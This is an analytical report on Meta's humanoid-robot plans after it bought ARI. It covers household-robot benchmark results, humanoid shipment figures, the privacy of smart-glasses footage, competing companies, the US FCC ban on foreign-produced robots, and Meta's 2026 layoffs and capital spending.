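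The best recent data come from Figure, which reported in September 2026 on trials of its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behavior, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

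If each task had 20 steps and the robots never recovered from a mistake, those two rates would correspond to about 97% and 89% success per step. The improvement is large and strengthens the founders' case for recordings of people, but it doesn't show whether the same spending on teleoperation would have achieved as much. A robot that leaves nearly half its tasks unfinished still needs somebody at home to finish them.

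Robots did much worse in Stanford's AI Index, which put their failure rate on household tasks at roughly 88%, according to Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. This contradicts Figure's result less than it seems to, because robots trained for three kinds of task chosen by their maker will do better than robots given a broad list.

Conversely, robots can "beat" a challenge without being reliable at it. The roboticist who devised one set of household tests told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. Physical Intelligence's robots had turned a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensing, which he had thought impossible. This is evidence against the view that robots need touch for every delicate job. However, Rivière and Denain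 put the robots' average success on those tests at only about 52%.

So far, robots have been dependable at repetitive work with plain items. A DYNA Robotics robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. Rivière and Denain put the napkin robot's speed at roughly 60% of a person's. But 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute per napkin for that figure to hold, and it may overstate the robot's relative speed.

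### Robots around people who move

At home, people often move the objects a robot is working with, for example by taking a bowl it was about to pick up or putting away half the dishes. Robots that "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors", as Meta described ARI's aim, would be valuable here, but ARI published no test of this. The founders' experiments with human recordings did involve predicting people's movements, but only to decide how the robot should move its own hands, which is a different problem from predicting what another person in the room is about to do.

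Part of the difficulty is timing. Suppose a person's hand moves at 1 meter a second. If a policy takes one picture and then carries out half a second of planned movements, the hand will end up 50 centimeters from where the picture shows it. With 20 new decisions a second, the gap shrinks to about 5 centimeters. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds per action, so it would be far too slow to keep up with the hand.

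A fast robot can still respond wrongly when a person handles the objects it is working with. Demonstrations usually show a robot working alone, so a policy learns that objects stay put unless the robot moves them. When the task is to stack three bowls and a person stacks one, the policy has to recognize that this step is done. If the person picks up a bowl just to look at it, the robot should wait rather than grab it.

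*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated test of these situations. Two of the authors work at Meta. In the test's 37 tasks, an animated person moves while the robot works, and some of the person's actions start only when the robot's gripper gets close to an object. Touching the person counts as failure.

The researchers trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 100 times per task. The best was π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier model. They compared the policies with two hand-written programs that knew exactly where every object was. Only one of these programs also knew what the person was doing, and it succeeded 99% of the time, so the tasks are feasible.

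| What the person does | π0 | Program that doesn't know what the person is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Shows what they want, such as by offering an object | 16% | 38% |
| Does part of the job | 16% | 54% |
| Interrupts, such as by picking up an object to inspect it | 9% | 0% |
| Does something unrelated nearby | 31% | 97% |
| All tasks | 19% | 48% |

The second program almost always succeeded when a person worked beside it but failed when the person interrupted it. π0, the learned policy, had a similar problem with some tasks. It stacked three bowls in 93% of attempts when the person beside it was doing something else, but in only 2% when the person helped.

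Reading people better wouldn't be enough, though. Between 60% and 66% of the learned policies' failures came from handling objects badly or not recovering after the person changed something, and another 22% to 27% were collisions. π0 completed about twice as many tasks as a simpler policy called ACT, but it touched the person in 21% of its attempts, compared with 10% for ACT. A policy that completes more tasks therefore isn't necessarily safer.

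The researchers also compared matching tasks with and without a person, because the 19% success rate could have meant only that the tasks were hard. When trained on each task separately, ACT succeeded 42% of the time with no one around and 10% with people around. Demonstrations that included people raised the success rate around people to 15%.

The researchers then tried one of the tasks, emptying a bin, on a real arm. The arm succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts when working alone, 4 of 30 when a person did part of the job, and none when a person interrupted. Training with simulated people raised the successes from 4 to 10 when a person did part of the job, but the arm still failed every time it was interrupted. This was a small test with one arm, and the simulated people followed scripts, while real people also react to the robot. Even so, the results suggest that published success rates from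 quiet laboratories overstate how well robots would do in a busy kitchen.

Glasses might help with the "understand" part of Meta's description. For *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 people making 1,836 requests to a teleoperated household robot while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze. They then asked an AI model to work out the sequence of steps each person wanted. From the words alone, it got the whole sequence right 30% of the time. The robot's cameras raised this to 64%, the wearer's view to 72% and the wearer's gaze to 78%.

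Gaze itself added less than it might seem from those numbers. When the researchers assumed that people look at the middle of their view, the model scored 75%. Gaze was more useful for locating objects, where it raised accuracy from 71% to 78%. Meta could therefore use its glasses to show a robot which cup its owner means, as well as to record how people pick up cups. But the model only had to work out a plan, and a robot would still have to carry it out while its owner moved around.

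Meta's phrase is therefore best read as describing ARI's research goal. The best published policy in HARP-Bench is far from that goal, and no public evidence shows that ARI's policy was closer.

### What the humanoids on the market do

Customers are buying humanoids anyway. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 16,000 others shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Companies shipped just over 13,000 in all of 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 of those, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

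These totals are approximate. For the first half of 2026, the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The figures may differ partly because of what counts as a humanoid, since companies in this market also sell two-armed robots on wheels. All the sources report that shipments grew quickly and that most came from China.

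Counterpoint Research also breaks down its first-half figure by use, which gives roughly these numbers:

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | More than 60% | More than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | About 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | About 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | About 1,100 |

A robot that dances at a trade show repeats movements prepared in advance, and it doesn't matter if its hand is 5 centimeters off. A robot receptionist mostly has to talk, point and avoid bumping into visitors. Both can be good businesses, and renting out performing robots is popular in China. But neither job takes much of the skill needed to load a dishwasher or pack a box.

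Companies also buy humanoids to record training data, often with a person controlling them, so part of the demand for humanoids comes from the effort to make them useful. Leju Robotics, the fifth-largest maker, has placed its robots in several data-production centers.

Only about 4,000 of the robots shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses, and some of those were for pilot projects. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robotic units, most of them with little autonomy. The industrial share is rising, but HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Counterpoint Research expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and research within five years. That shift is much less certain than Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 shipments for 2026, which looks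 safe because companies need to ship only about 12,000 in the last quarter to reach it.

### How to tell when a humanoid is ready

Shipment figures measure sales, and existing comparisons mostly rank robots against each other. In RoboArena, a community tournament, volunteers run two policies on the same task and judge which did better. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach because it requires fewer expensive trials. But rankings don't show how often a policy fails, and one that wins every match can still drop one plate in ten. Rankings are also open to abuse. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as judges but often failed to complete their assigned evaluations.

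The most informative measure of a household robot would be the share of whole chores it finishes over several weeks, in houses that are not in its training data, while the residents are home. The developer should also report every time a person took over remotely. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. That seems plausible for laundry, where a failure means a crumpled shirt. For dishes, the developer would also have to report how often the robot breaks something.

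Injuries need a separate and much stricter count that includes falls. Suppose a household robot does five chores a day and its maker wants to show that it causes no more than one serious accident in ten years, or 18,250 chores. If testers see no accidents in N chores, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N, so they would need almost 55,000 chores without a serious accident. A hundred homes could provide that many in about 110 days, which is well within Meta's means, but a laboratory test of 20 or 30 attempts is far too small.

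For a paid job, an employer needs to know the cost of the finished work. If C is the hourly cost of owning and running the robot, H the hourly cost of the people who help it, and s its output of acceptable work as a share of a worker's, then the cost of one worker-hour of output is

cost = (C + H) / s

If a robot costs $6 an hour and needs help three times an hour, for two minutes each time, from someone paid $20 an hour, the help adds $2 and brings the total to $8 an hour. At a quarter of a worker's speed, the robot would cost $32 to do what the worker does in an hour for $20. At half the worker's speed, it would cost $16, making it cheaper than the worker.

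Humanoid makers rarely publish s or H, but AGIBOT has started measuring productive robot work, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026). To be convincing, such figures should cover full shifts on a customer's own products over several months, including the hours when the robot was charging, broken or waiting for somebody to free it.

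## Whether Meta has an advantage over its rivals

Nobody yet sells a humanoid that an owner can leave unsupervised in a messy kitchen, so Meta hasn't missed the market. But it has to reach it before companies that already own robots, factories or warehouses. Meta's possible advantages are its smart glasses and wristband, its computing power, its AI models and its access to consumers. Large rivals can match the last three. The glasses are harder to match, but Meta may not be able to use much of what they record.

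### Computing power, AI models and customers

Computing power is probably Meta's weakest claim to an advantage. Renting enough of it to train Nvidia's controller for whole-body movement would cost about $54,000. Google and Amazon also have enormous data centers and rent them out, so a start-up can buy the computing it needs. Large data centers would matter more if developers began training on tens of millions of hours of video, but Google would be as ready for that as Meta.

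Meta's models help with only part of the problem. In September 2026, Meta announced Muse, the AI agent that Bosworth wants to put in a robot. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat interface like a text thread and an agent that runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Muse is meant to work for longer and take more initiative than a typical chatbot. An agent like this could work out that "get ready for guests" means clearing the table and loading the dishwasher, but not how a robot's hand should hold a wet glass. Google also has a strong language model, and its DeepMind laboratory already develops models for controlling robots.

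Meta already reaches consumers through the camera glasses it sells in ordinary eyewear shops. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays more than tripled from 2023 to 2024, then more than doubled year over year in each half of 2025. But people who buy glasses to take photos won't necessarily buy a robot that costs as much as a car. Amazon has a larger retail business and already has Alexa in many homes.

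### What the glasses record

People discussing Meta's advantage often confuse two kinds of glasses it makes. The Project Aria glasses used in Pinto's experiments are research equipment with extra tracking cameras. Ray-Ban Meta glasses are consumer products for taking photos and short videos, listening to music and asking Meta's assistant questions. The Aria experiments therefore don't show that a robot could learn as much from recordings made with the consumer glasses.

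Without the extra cameras, software has to work out the head's movement mostly from the video, and any error shifts the estimated position of the hands. Even with Aria, those positions were off by 1 to 2 centimeters in one of the experiments. Researchers have trained useful models on less precise video, but these errors make each hour of video less valuable.

The bigger difference is in what people choose to record. Somebody in an Aria study might film a whole chore from start to finish, while the owner of a pair of Ray-Bans is more likely to film a concert or a child on a swing. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5 million people own the glasses, half of them let Meta train on their footage, and one minute of video per person reaches Meta each day. The useful hours per year are then

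5,000,000 × 0.5 × (365 / 60) × *u* ≈ 15.2 million × *u*

where *u* is the share that shows hands doing something a robot could learn from. These inputs are guesses. At 1%, Meta would get about 152,000 hours, and at 0.1%, about 15,000. The public collection recorded by factory workers already has more than 100,000 hours, so Meta would need a usable share of about 0.7% just to match it each year.

Meta could instead recruit people to film chores, perhaps in return for cheaper glasses, but rivals could do the same. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, a million hours of recordings would cost $20 million in wages, which any large company and many start-ups could afford. Investors are also funding suppliers. According to a November headline on TechNode, GenRobot AI, a start-up that deals in robot-training data, raised $100 million. Neither Figure nor Nvidia sells consumer glasses, yet Figure's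 home trials improved greatly with human recordings, and Nvidia used more than 20,000 hours of them.

The glasses would give Meta a clear advantage only if robots keep improving when trained on well over a million hours of recordings. Fifty million hours would cost $1 billion in wages, so rivals would struggle to match a company that got them free. The experiments so far suggest that each extra hour still helps, but by a shrinking amount, so such an advantage is possible but risky to count on.

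### Who has agreed to the recording

Meta trains its AI on images from the glasses unless the owner opts out. It began offering that choice in September 2026, according to *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026). Bell's follow-up, *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (2026), explains that the setting also affects whether workers can review an owner's photos and videos. *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them* (Parvez, 2026) advises owners to turn off cloud storage as well.

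The choice followed complaints about people looking at the footage. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) cites a Guardian investigation and says contractors can review some of the images that wearers send to Meta AI. Video that never leaves the owner's phone is presumably useless for training. None of these reports says that Meta uses the footage for robots, and an image sent with a question about a restaurant menu would teach a robot very little.

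Opt-out settings usually produce far more data than opt-in settings, because most people leave settings alone. But not opting out is poor evidence of consent. Many owners won't know the setting exists, and few who bought the glasses to take holiday photos would expect their data to be used to train robots.

The people being filmed have no setting to change. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, the woman complained, "I had no say". Children, guests and cleaners in a wearer's home are in the same position. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned people about buying or even using the glasses (Klosowski, 2026, *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans*). If distrust leads owners to take their glasses off indoors, the first footage Meta loses will be from places like kitchens.

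Robot training needs footage of hands and objects more than faces, so Meta could blur the faces before it uses a video. This would solve much of the problem for a robot that only washes pans. But Meta said it bought ARI partly for robots that understand and predict human behavior, and a model can hardly learn how people move around each other from footage without other people in it.

European law may become more permissive. Companies there need a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking when its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments support changes that would explicitly accept legitimate interest as a basis for training AI and remove an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament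 also has to agree before the changes become law. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on smart glasses, partly because of gaps in protection for bystanders.

American law varies by state. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's "hand or face geometry". Courts would have to decide whether tracking 21 points on a hand counts as such a scan. Meta has reason to be careful, since it paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over face recognition on Facebook.

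### Could the glasses and wristband control a robot?

SiliconANGLE, a trade publication, speculated that people could steer a robot with the glasses and wristband, but Meta has announced no such product. The wristband, called the Neural Band, reads muscle signals so people can control the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses with gestures.

Steering a robot with a wristband would be much harder than choosing a menu item, which takes one gesture. To drive a robot's arm, the system would need the position of the operator's arm many times a second, which a wristband alone doesn't measure well. The operator also couldn't feel what the robot touched. Robot data would be cheaper to collect this way, but this would still be teleoperation, so it would still take someone's time.

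The wristband might be more useful for recording people. Muscles produce stronger signals when a hand squeezes harder, so a band could roughly measure force, which video doesn't record, without requiring a glove. It couldn't show which fingertip was slipping. If Meta could make even this rough measurement reliable, it would have force data that rivals using ordinary head cameras don't have.

### What the rivals control

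The companies closest to Meta's plans have very different assets:

| Company | Main assets for humanoids | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Glasses, headsets, AI models, the ARI team | No robot factory and few workplaces of its own for robots |
| Amazon | Warehouses, more than a million robots, an online shop, Fauna | No humanoid that can do heavy or varied chores |
| Tesla | Factories and experience making motors and batteries | Little data on skilled hands |
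| Google DeepMind | Language models and models for many kinds of robot | Depends on other companies' robots |
| Physical Intelligence | A large collection of robot data and widely used models | No mass-produced robot |
| Figure | Its own humanoid, factory and home recordings | Still fails almost half of its home trials |
| Nvidia | Robot computers, simulators and a shared robot platform | Needs other companies to find customers |

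Amazon's warehouses may be more valuable than Meta's glasses, at least for the next few years. Amazon can put a robot to work, count its mistakes, calculate what they cost and keep the recordings. Those recordings show how robots fail, which Meta can't learn from glasses footage of people. Amazon can also use a robot that is only good enough for one narrow job. It reportedly has a large robot model as well, although reports of it appeared only in December 2026.

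Tesla has a similar opportunity in its car factories, and it could build humanoids in large numbers if it found a use for them. Meta has data centers, where its Infra Robotics group is already trying to automate work. That work includes plenty of handling of cables and servers, but very little of it resembles housework.

Physical Intelligence and Figure are much smaller than Meta, but robots are their whole business, so they don't have to design them around an assistant or a line of glasses. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, are reportedly entering robotics too. That would give Chinese hardware makers another domestic source of models, so Meta would have less reason to expect their business.

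### What a company gets when it buys a small robotics team

Amazon bought Fauna Robotics in March 2026, less than two months after Fauna introduced its first robot, Sprout. Fortune reports that Sprout is 3.5 feet tall and costs $50,000, and that Fauna offered it mainly to university and company laboratories that wanted to develop software for home robots. Disney was an early customer. The robot can dance, pick up a teddy bear and get up from a chair, but it can't lift heavy objects.

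Amazon didn't disclose what it paid for Fauna, just as Meta didn't for ARI. Amazon got a finished robot and some customers, and Fauna still operates under its own name as "an Amazon company". Meta got a research team, which it absorbed into a larger laboratory. Pinto helped found both start-ups, but he left Fauna and now works for Meta.

Earlier deals show that the result depends heavily on what the buyer does next. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012. Kiva already had working robots, Amazon had warehouses to put them in, and the purchase became the basis of Amazon's robot fleet. Google bought eight robotics companies around 2013, including Boston Dynamics, and put Andy Rubin, who had led Android, in charge. Google had excellent engineers but no clear use for their robots. Rubin left the following year, the companies never produced a common product,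 and Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017.

A rival can also get a startup's people and technology without buying the company. In 2024, Amazon licensed the models of Covariant, a maker of AI for warehouse robots, and hired its founders and about a quarter of its staff. That gave Amazon most of the same things Meta probably wanted from ARI.

The most encouraging example for Meta is its own wristband, the Neural Band. Facebook bought CTRL-labs, a start-up that decoded muscle signals, in 2019, and the team's research became a product when the band went on sale in 2025. If ARI followed the same six-year schedule, its work would reach customers in 2032.

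Meta also can't own most of what made the ARI founders attractive. Their university papers are public, the designs for their touch sensor are free, and their former students can work for anyone. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Meta gets ARI's unpublished code and data, and the judgment of people who have seen many of these methods fail. That judgment could save Meta a year of unpromising experiments, but only while they stay.

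### Why phone makers chose Android

Meta hopes to supply software to other robot makers, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. Phone makers had strong reasons to adopt Android. When Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, most of its competitors had nothing comparable, and writing a modern operating system would have taken them years. Microsoft charged a fee for each phone that used Windows Mobile, while Google gave Android away. One system could also run on many phones, since nearly all had a touchscreen, a radio and processors from the same family. As more people bought Android phones, developers wrote more apps, which made later Android phones easier to sell.

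Robot makers are in a different position from phone makers. No company has yet released a humanoid so good that the others need help to survive. Robot bodies vary much more than phones do, and a model that controls one hand may need new training to control another. There is also no large collection of robot apps to attract customers.

A shared model could have its own app effect if every robot sent back recordings. If a robot in one home dropped a strangely shaped jug, the next version of the model could handle that jug in every home. Each manufacturer that joined would improve the model for the others. But manufacturers would have to let Meta collect data from their customers' homes, and some would see that data as their best chance of building their own model.

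Cost is the strongest argument for sharing a robot model. If developing a competitive one costs $100 million a year, an assumed figure, a manufacturer that sells 5,000 robots a year would have to add $20,000 to the price of each to recover the cost, and one that sells 500 would have to add $200,000. A license at $2,000 per robot would be much cheaper for both.

It would be a much worse deal for Meta, which would have to license its software for 50,000 robots a year to recover its costs. Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, and many of those only needed to dance or greet visitors. For now, Meta would have to subsidize the software, as Google did with Android, and hope to earn money from something else.

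Manufacturers also have alternatives to Meta. In June 2026, Unitree announced the H2 Plus, a humanoid that serves as a reference design for Nvidia's GR00T platform. Liu and Tao write that the robot gives researchers advanced hardware and open software without tying them to a proprietary system. Nvidia is already doing part of what Bosworth proposed, with one of the manufacturers that Meta approached in 2025. Google DeepMind also announced an agreement with Boston Dynamics at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to a news item listed beside Heath's interview on an aggregator.

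Nvidia has an important advantage in these negotiations because it doesn't sell humanoids to consumers, whereas Meta may one day compete with its own licensees. Phone makers know the risk of relying on one supplier. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app if they wanted its app store.

Small manufacturers with good hardware and no AI team could still adopt Meta's model, as phone makers adopted Android, if it were clearly better than the free models. Figure and Tesla, which regard the software as their most important product, are much less likely to adopt it.

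### Fourier and the American ban

Meta got a humanoid body quickly with Max, but it built Max with Fourier in China, and American rules now make robots produced there very hard to sell in the United States. In late July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put mobile robots made abroad on its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers a national security threat. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and new models on the list can't get it. Fortune (2026) reports that China's share of the humanoid market is about 85% and that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism.

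The definition covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and control software. An FCC fact sheet (2026) names humanoids and four-legged robots as examples. Max weighs about 48 kilograms (more than 100 pounds) and would almost certainly qualify.

Meta gains no advantage from being American. The FCC's formal notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), applies to robots based on where they are produced, regardless of who owns the company. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. Designing the robot or writing its software in California isn't enough to make it domestic.

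For a robot with $20,000 of components, foreign parts would have to cost less than $7,000. Morrison Foerster says the threshold will rise to 75% in 2029, lowering that limit to $5,000. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the new threshold as 70%, but the federal purchasing rule that the test comes from sets it at 75%. Morrison Foerster notes that this rule also waives the component test for off-the-shelf products. A mass-market household robot might benefit from the waiver, but K&L Gates, citing FCC guidance, mentions no such exception. Meta's lawyers would want to resolve this before the company chose a factory.

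The Department of War can exempt a robot from the ban. Producers must apply by January 1, 2028, list every component, and commit money to moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a product that relies heavily on China. Models that the FCC authorized before the ban can stay on sale, but hardware changes need a waiver. The FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. A new consumer robot from Meta would not benefit from either arrangement.

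Meta can continue its research for now. Companies may import up to 4,000 unauthorized foreign robots for research and development, but the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, K&L Gates reports. Forty robots would be enough for a laboratory but would slow the kind of safety trial that a household robot needs. If each robot did five chores a day, 40 robots would take about 275 days to complete 55,000 chores, compared with 110 days for 100 robots.

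The security concerns are real. K&L Gates describes a flaw discovered in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots. An earlier flaw in Unitree's robots let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby. Making robots in America wouldn't fix badly written software, so Meta would have to protect its robots from the same attacks wherever it made them.

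Work on Max 2 started in September, more than a month after the ban, so Meta evidently still finds Fourier useful. Meta could use the robots only as prototypes, sell a later model outside the United States, or move production. RoboStore, an American distributor of Chinese humanoids, sped up its plans to manufacture in the United States after the ban, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Moving would be expensive. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst interviewed by Liu and Tao, says that Chinese humanoids cost a fraction of what comparable American ones do because their motors, gears and sensors come from local suppliers. Global Times has an interest in that argument, but China's share of the market supports it.

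Meta may depend on Fourier for software as well as parts. TMTPost reports that Max has a separate software platform for controlling its movement. If Fourier wrote that platform, the ARI team would have to replace it before Meta could easily switch to another robot body.

The ban helps companies that can make robots and most of their parts in the United States, and Tesla is better placed to do that than Meta. It also makes Meta's original plan to supply other manufacturers more attractive. American manufacturers will have less Chinese competition at home, and Meta could sell them software without building a factory. But there are far fewer manufacturers in the United States than in China, and they would still have to find American parts.

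### How Meta could prove an advantage

Meta could measure the value of its glasses directly by training one model on 100,000 hours of recordings that any company can buy, and another on 100,000 hours from glasses owners who agreed to take part. Both models would get the same robot data and do the same chores in unfamiliar homes. If the second model did better, Meta's recordings would be more useful hour for hour. A third model, trained on every suitable hour that Meta could lawfully use, would show whether the quantity of recordings gives Meta an advantage that a rival couldn't buy for $20 million.

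A license would be stronger evidence than any of these experiments if the manufacturer had also tested Nvidia's platform and a free model, and had paid for Meta's with its own money. A renewal after Meta started selling its own robot would be stronger still.

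## Meta's layoffs and spending, and the jobs humanoids might do

Meta bought ARI while it was spending more than ever on AI and preparing to lay off a tenth of its staff. The dates and the amounts of money don't support the idea that Meta was firing people to pay for robots, though a reader could easily get that impression from Quartz's report on the deal, which also mentioned the spending and the layoffs.

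| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| January | Planned a restructuring with layoffs in May and November |
| April 23 | Confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its staff |
| Late April | Raised its forecast for capital spending to $125–145 billion |
| May 1 | Bought ARI |
| May 18 | Told 7,000 employees they would move to AI work |
| May 19 | Called off planning for the November layoffs |
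| May 20 | Laid off about 8,000 people |

### The layoffs

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced the cuts in an internal memo. Meta would lay off about 8,000 people and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Gale wrote that Meta wanted to run more efficiently and "to offset the other investments we're making". Fortune (2026) interpreted these investments as AI spending.

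Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that 7,000 of them would join new groups working on AI agents and apps, in what she called a "flatter" structure with smaller teams, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* reports that the layoffs hit engineering and product teams hardest. Meta had just under 78,000 employees at the end of March, so nearly one in five lost their job or was reassigned.

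Severance cost $1.18 billion, or almost $150,000 per person, according to the second-quarter results from Meta (2026). Those results give a headcount of 75,472 at the end of June, but that figure still includes the people Meta had laid off. Without them, it would be about 67,500.

Executives had considered going much further. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan for AI agents to do much of the daily work while small groups of employees supervised them. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, partly by moving people to new units. So Meta hoped to replace some office workers with AI, as well as to save money for data centers.

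Zuckerberg canceled the second round of layoffs the night before the first began. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributes this to AI agents that fell short of expectations. Reuters also found internal data suggesting that the agents weren't raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped, but it describes other pressures too. Employees were in "open revolt" because they believed Meta's AI projects were partly meant to replace them, and some investors were asking what Meta's spending had achieved.

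*Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring* (Ziyauddin, 2026) reports that in June Zuckerberg admitted mistakes and said there would be no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. In September, *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026) still described low morale and a culture that had turned "mercenary". *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (Erculisse, 2026) reports that in November Meta was preparing a voluntary departure plan for about 100 people in France, a third of its jobs there. The plan doesn't strictly break Zuckerberg's promise, which covered only company-wide layoffs.

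### Spending and cash flow

Before April, Meta expected to spend $115–135 billion in 2026 on capital expenses, which are long-lived things such as buildings and servers. It then raised the forecast to $125–145 billion, citing more expensive components and additional data-center costs.

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by October, Meta's spending forecast for the year was $135–145 billion. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, including $34.9 billion in the third quarter. To reach the low end of the forecast, it would have to spend about $49 billion in the last three months of the year.

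Meta's free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus its capital spending, was $43.6 billion in all of 2025. In 2026, it fell from about $12.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.8 billion in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third.

On October 30, the credit-rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It kept the company's rating at AA-, which is still a strong grade. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, gives the agency's projections:

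| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $140 billion | More than $225 billion | $252 billion |
| Free operating cash flow | −$22 billion | −$71 billion | −$39 billion |

S&P also warned that Meta's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its annual earnings, could rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1.0 as early as 2027. Much of the increase would come from data center leases, which S&P counts as debt.

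Meta's third-quarter revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, and it had $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it isn't about to run out of money. But S&P is concerned that Meta, unlike its rivals, isn't renting out computing power to other AI companies. Meta is relying on better advertising and on new products such as Muse, and S&P finds it "unclear" when these will bring in enough to cover their rising costs. A Meta spokesperson replied that the AI investments were already increasing engagement and improving returns for businesses. Neither S&P nor the spokesperson mentioned robots as a source of income.

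### Why ARI didn't cause the cuts

Executives started planning the layoffs in January, and Gale announced them eight days before the ARI deal closed. ARI was also far too small to matter to Meta's budget.

Meta didn't disclose the price, but its accounts give a rough limit. In the quarter when the deal closed, it spent $101 million in cash on all its acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets combined. The full cost of ARI may be higher, because Meta could have paid partly in stock or promised the founders more money later. Meta's capital spending, at $140 billion a year, comes to about $16 million an hour, so $101 million would cover a little over six hours. Even $1 billion would cover less than three days.

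Even if Meta paid each of the 20 newcomers $10 million a year, an unrealistically high figure, their salaries would total $200 million, or about 0.14% of its capital spending.

The layoffs could not have paid for the whole data center program. If an average employee costs Meta $400,000 a year in pay, stock and overhead, cutting 8,000 people and leaving 6,000 positions empty would save $5.6 billion a year, well short of the $10 billion that Meta added to its spending forecast in April. The savings look better in terms of profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If the extra $10 billion bought servers that last five years, it would reduce annual profit by $2 billion. Gale's word "offset" is therefore fair if it means softening the effect on profit.

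The layoffs and the ARI acquisition both reflected Meta's shift of money and people toward AI. The ARI team joined the division that benefited most. Someone who lost a product job in May could reasonably object that the company was still hiring roboticists, although the roboticists' pay was tiny compared with Meta's spending on data centers.

These priorities could also hurt the robotics program. Gerut reports that Meta will move some investment out of Reality Labs to fund AI. Meta Robotics Studio is probably part of Reality Labs. If so, the people building the robot's body could face cuts that don't affect the ARI team, which is in MSL.

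### Paid work or housework?

ARI's phrase "high value labor markets" suggests that the company wanted robots to do paid work, whereas most reports about Meta's humanoids mention household chores. ARI never named an occupation, so the phrase could refer to jobs with high hourly wages, such as skilled trades, or to jobs with modest wages that employ millions of people.

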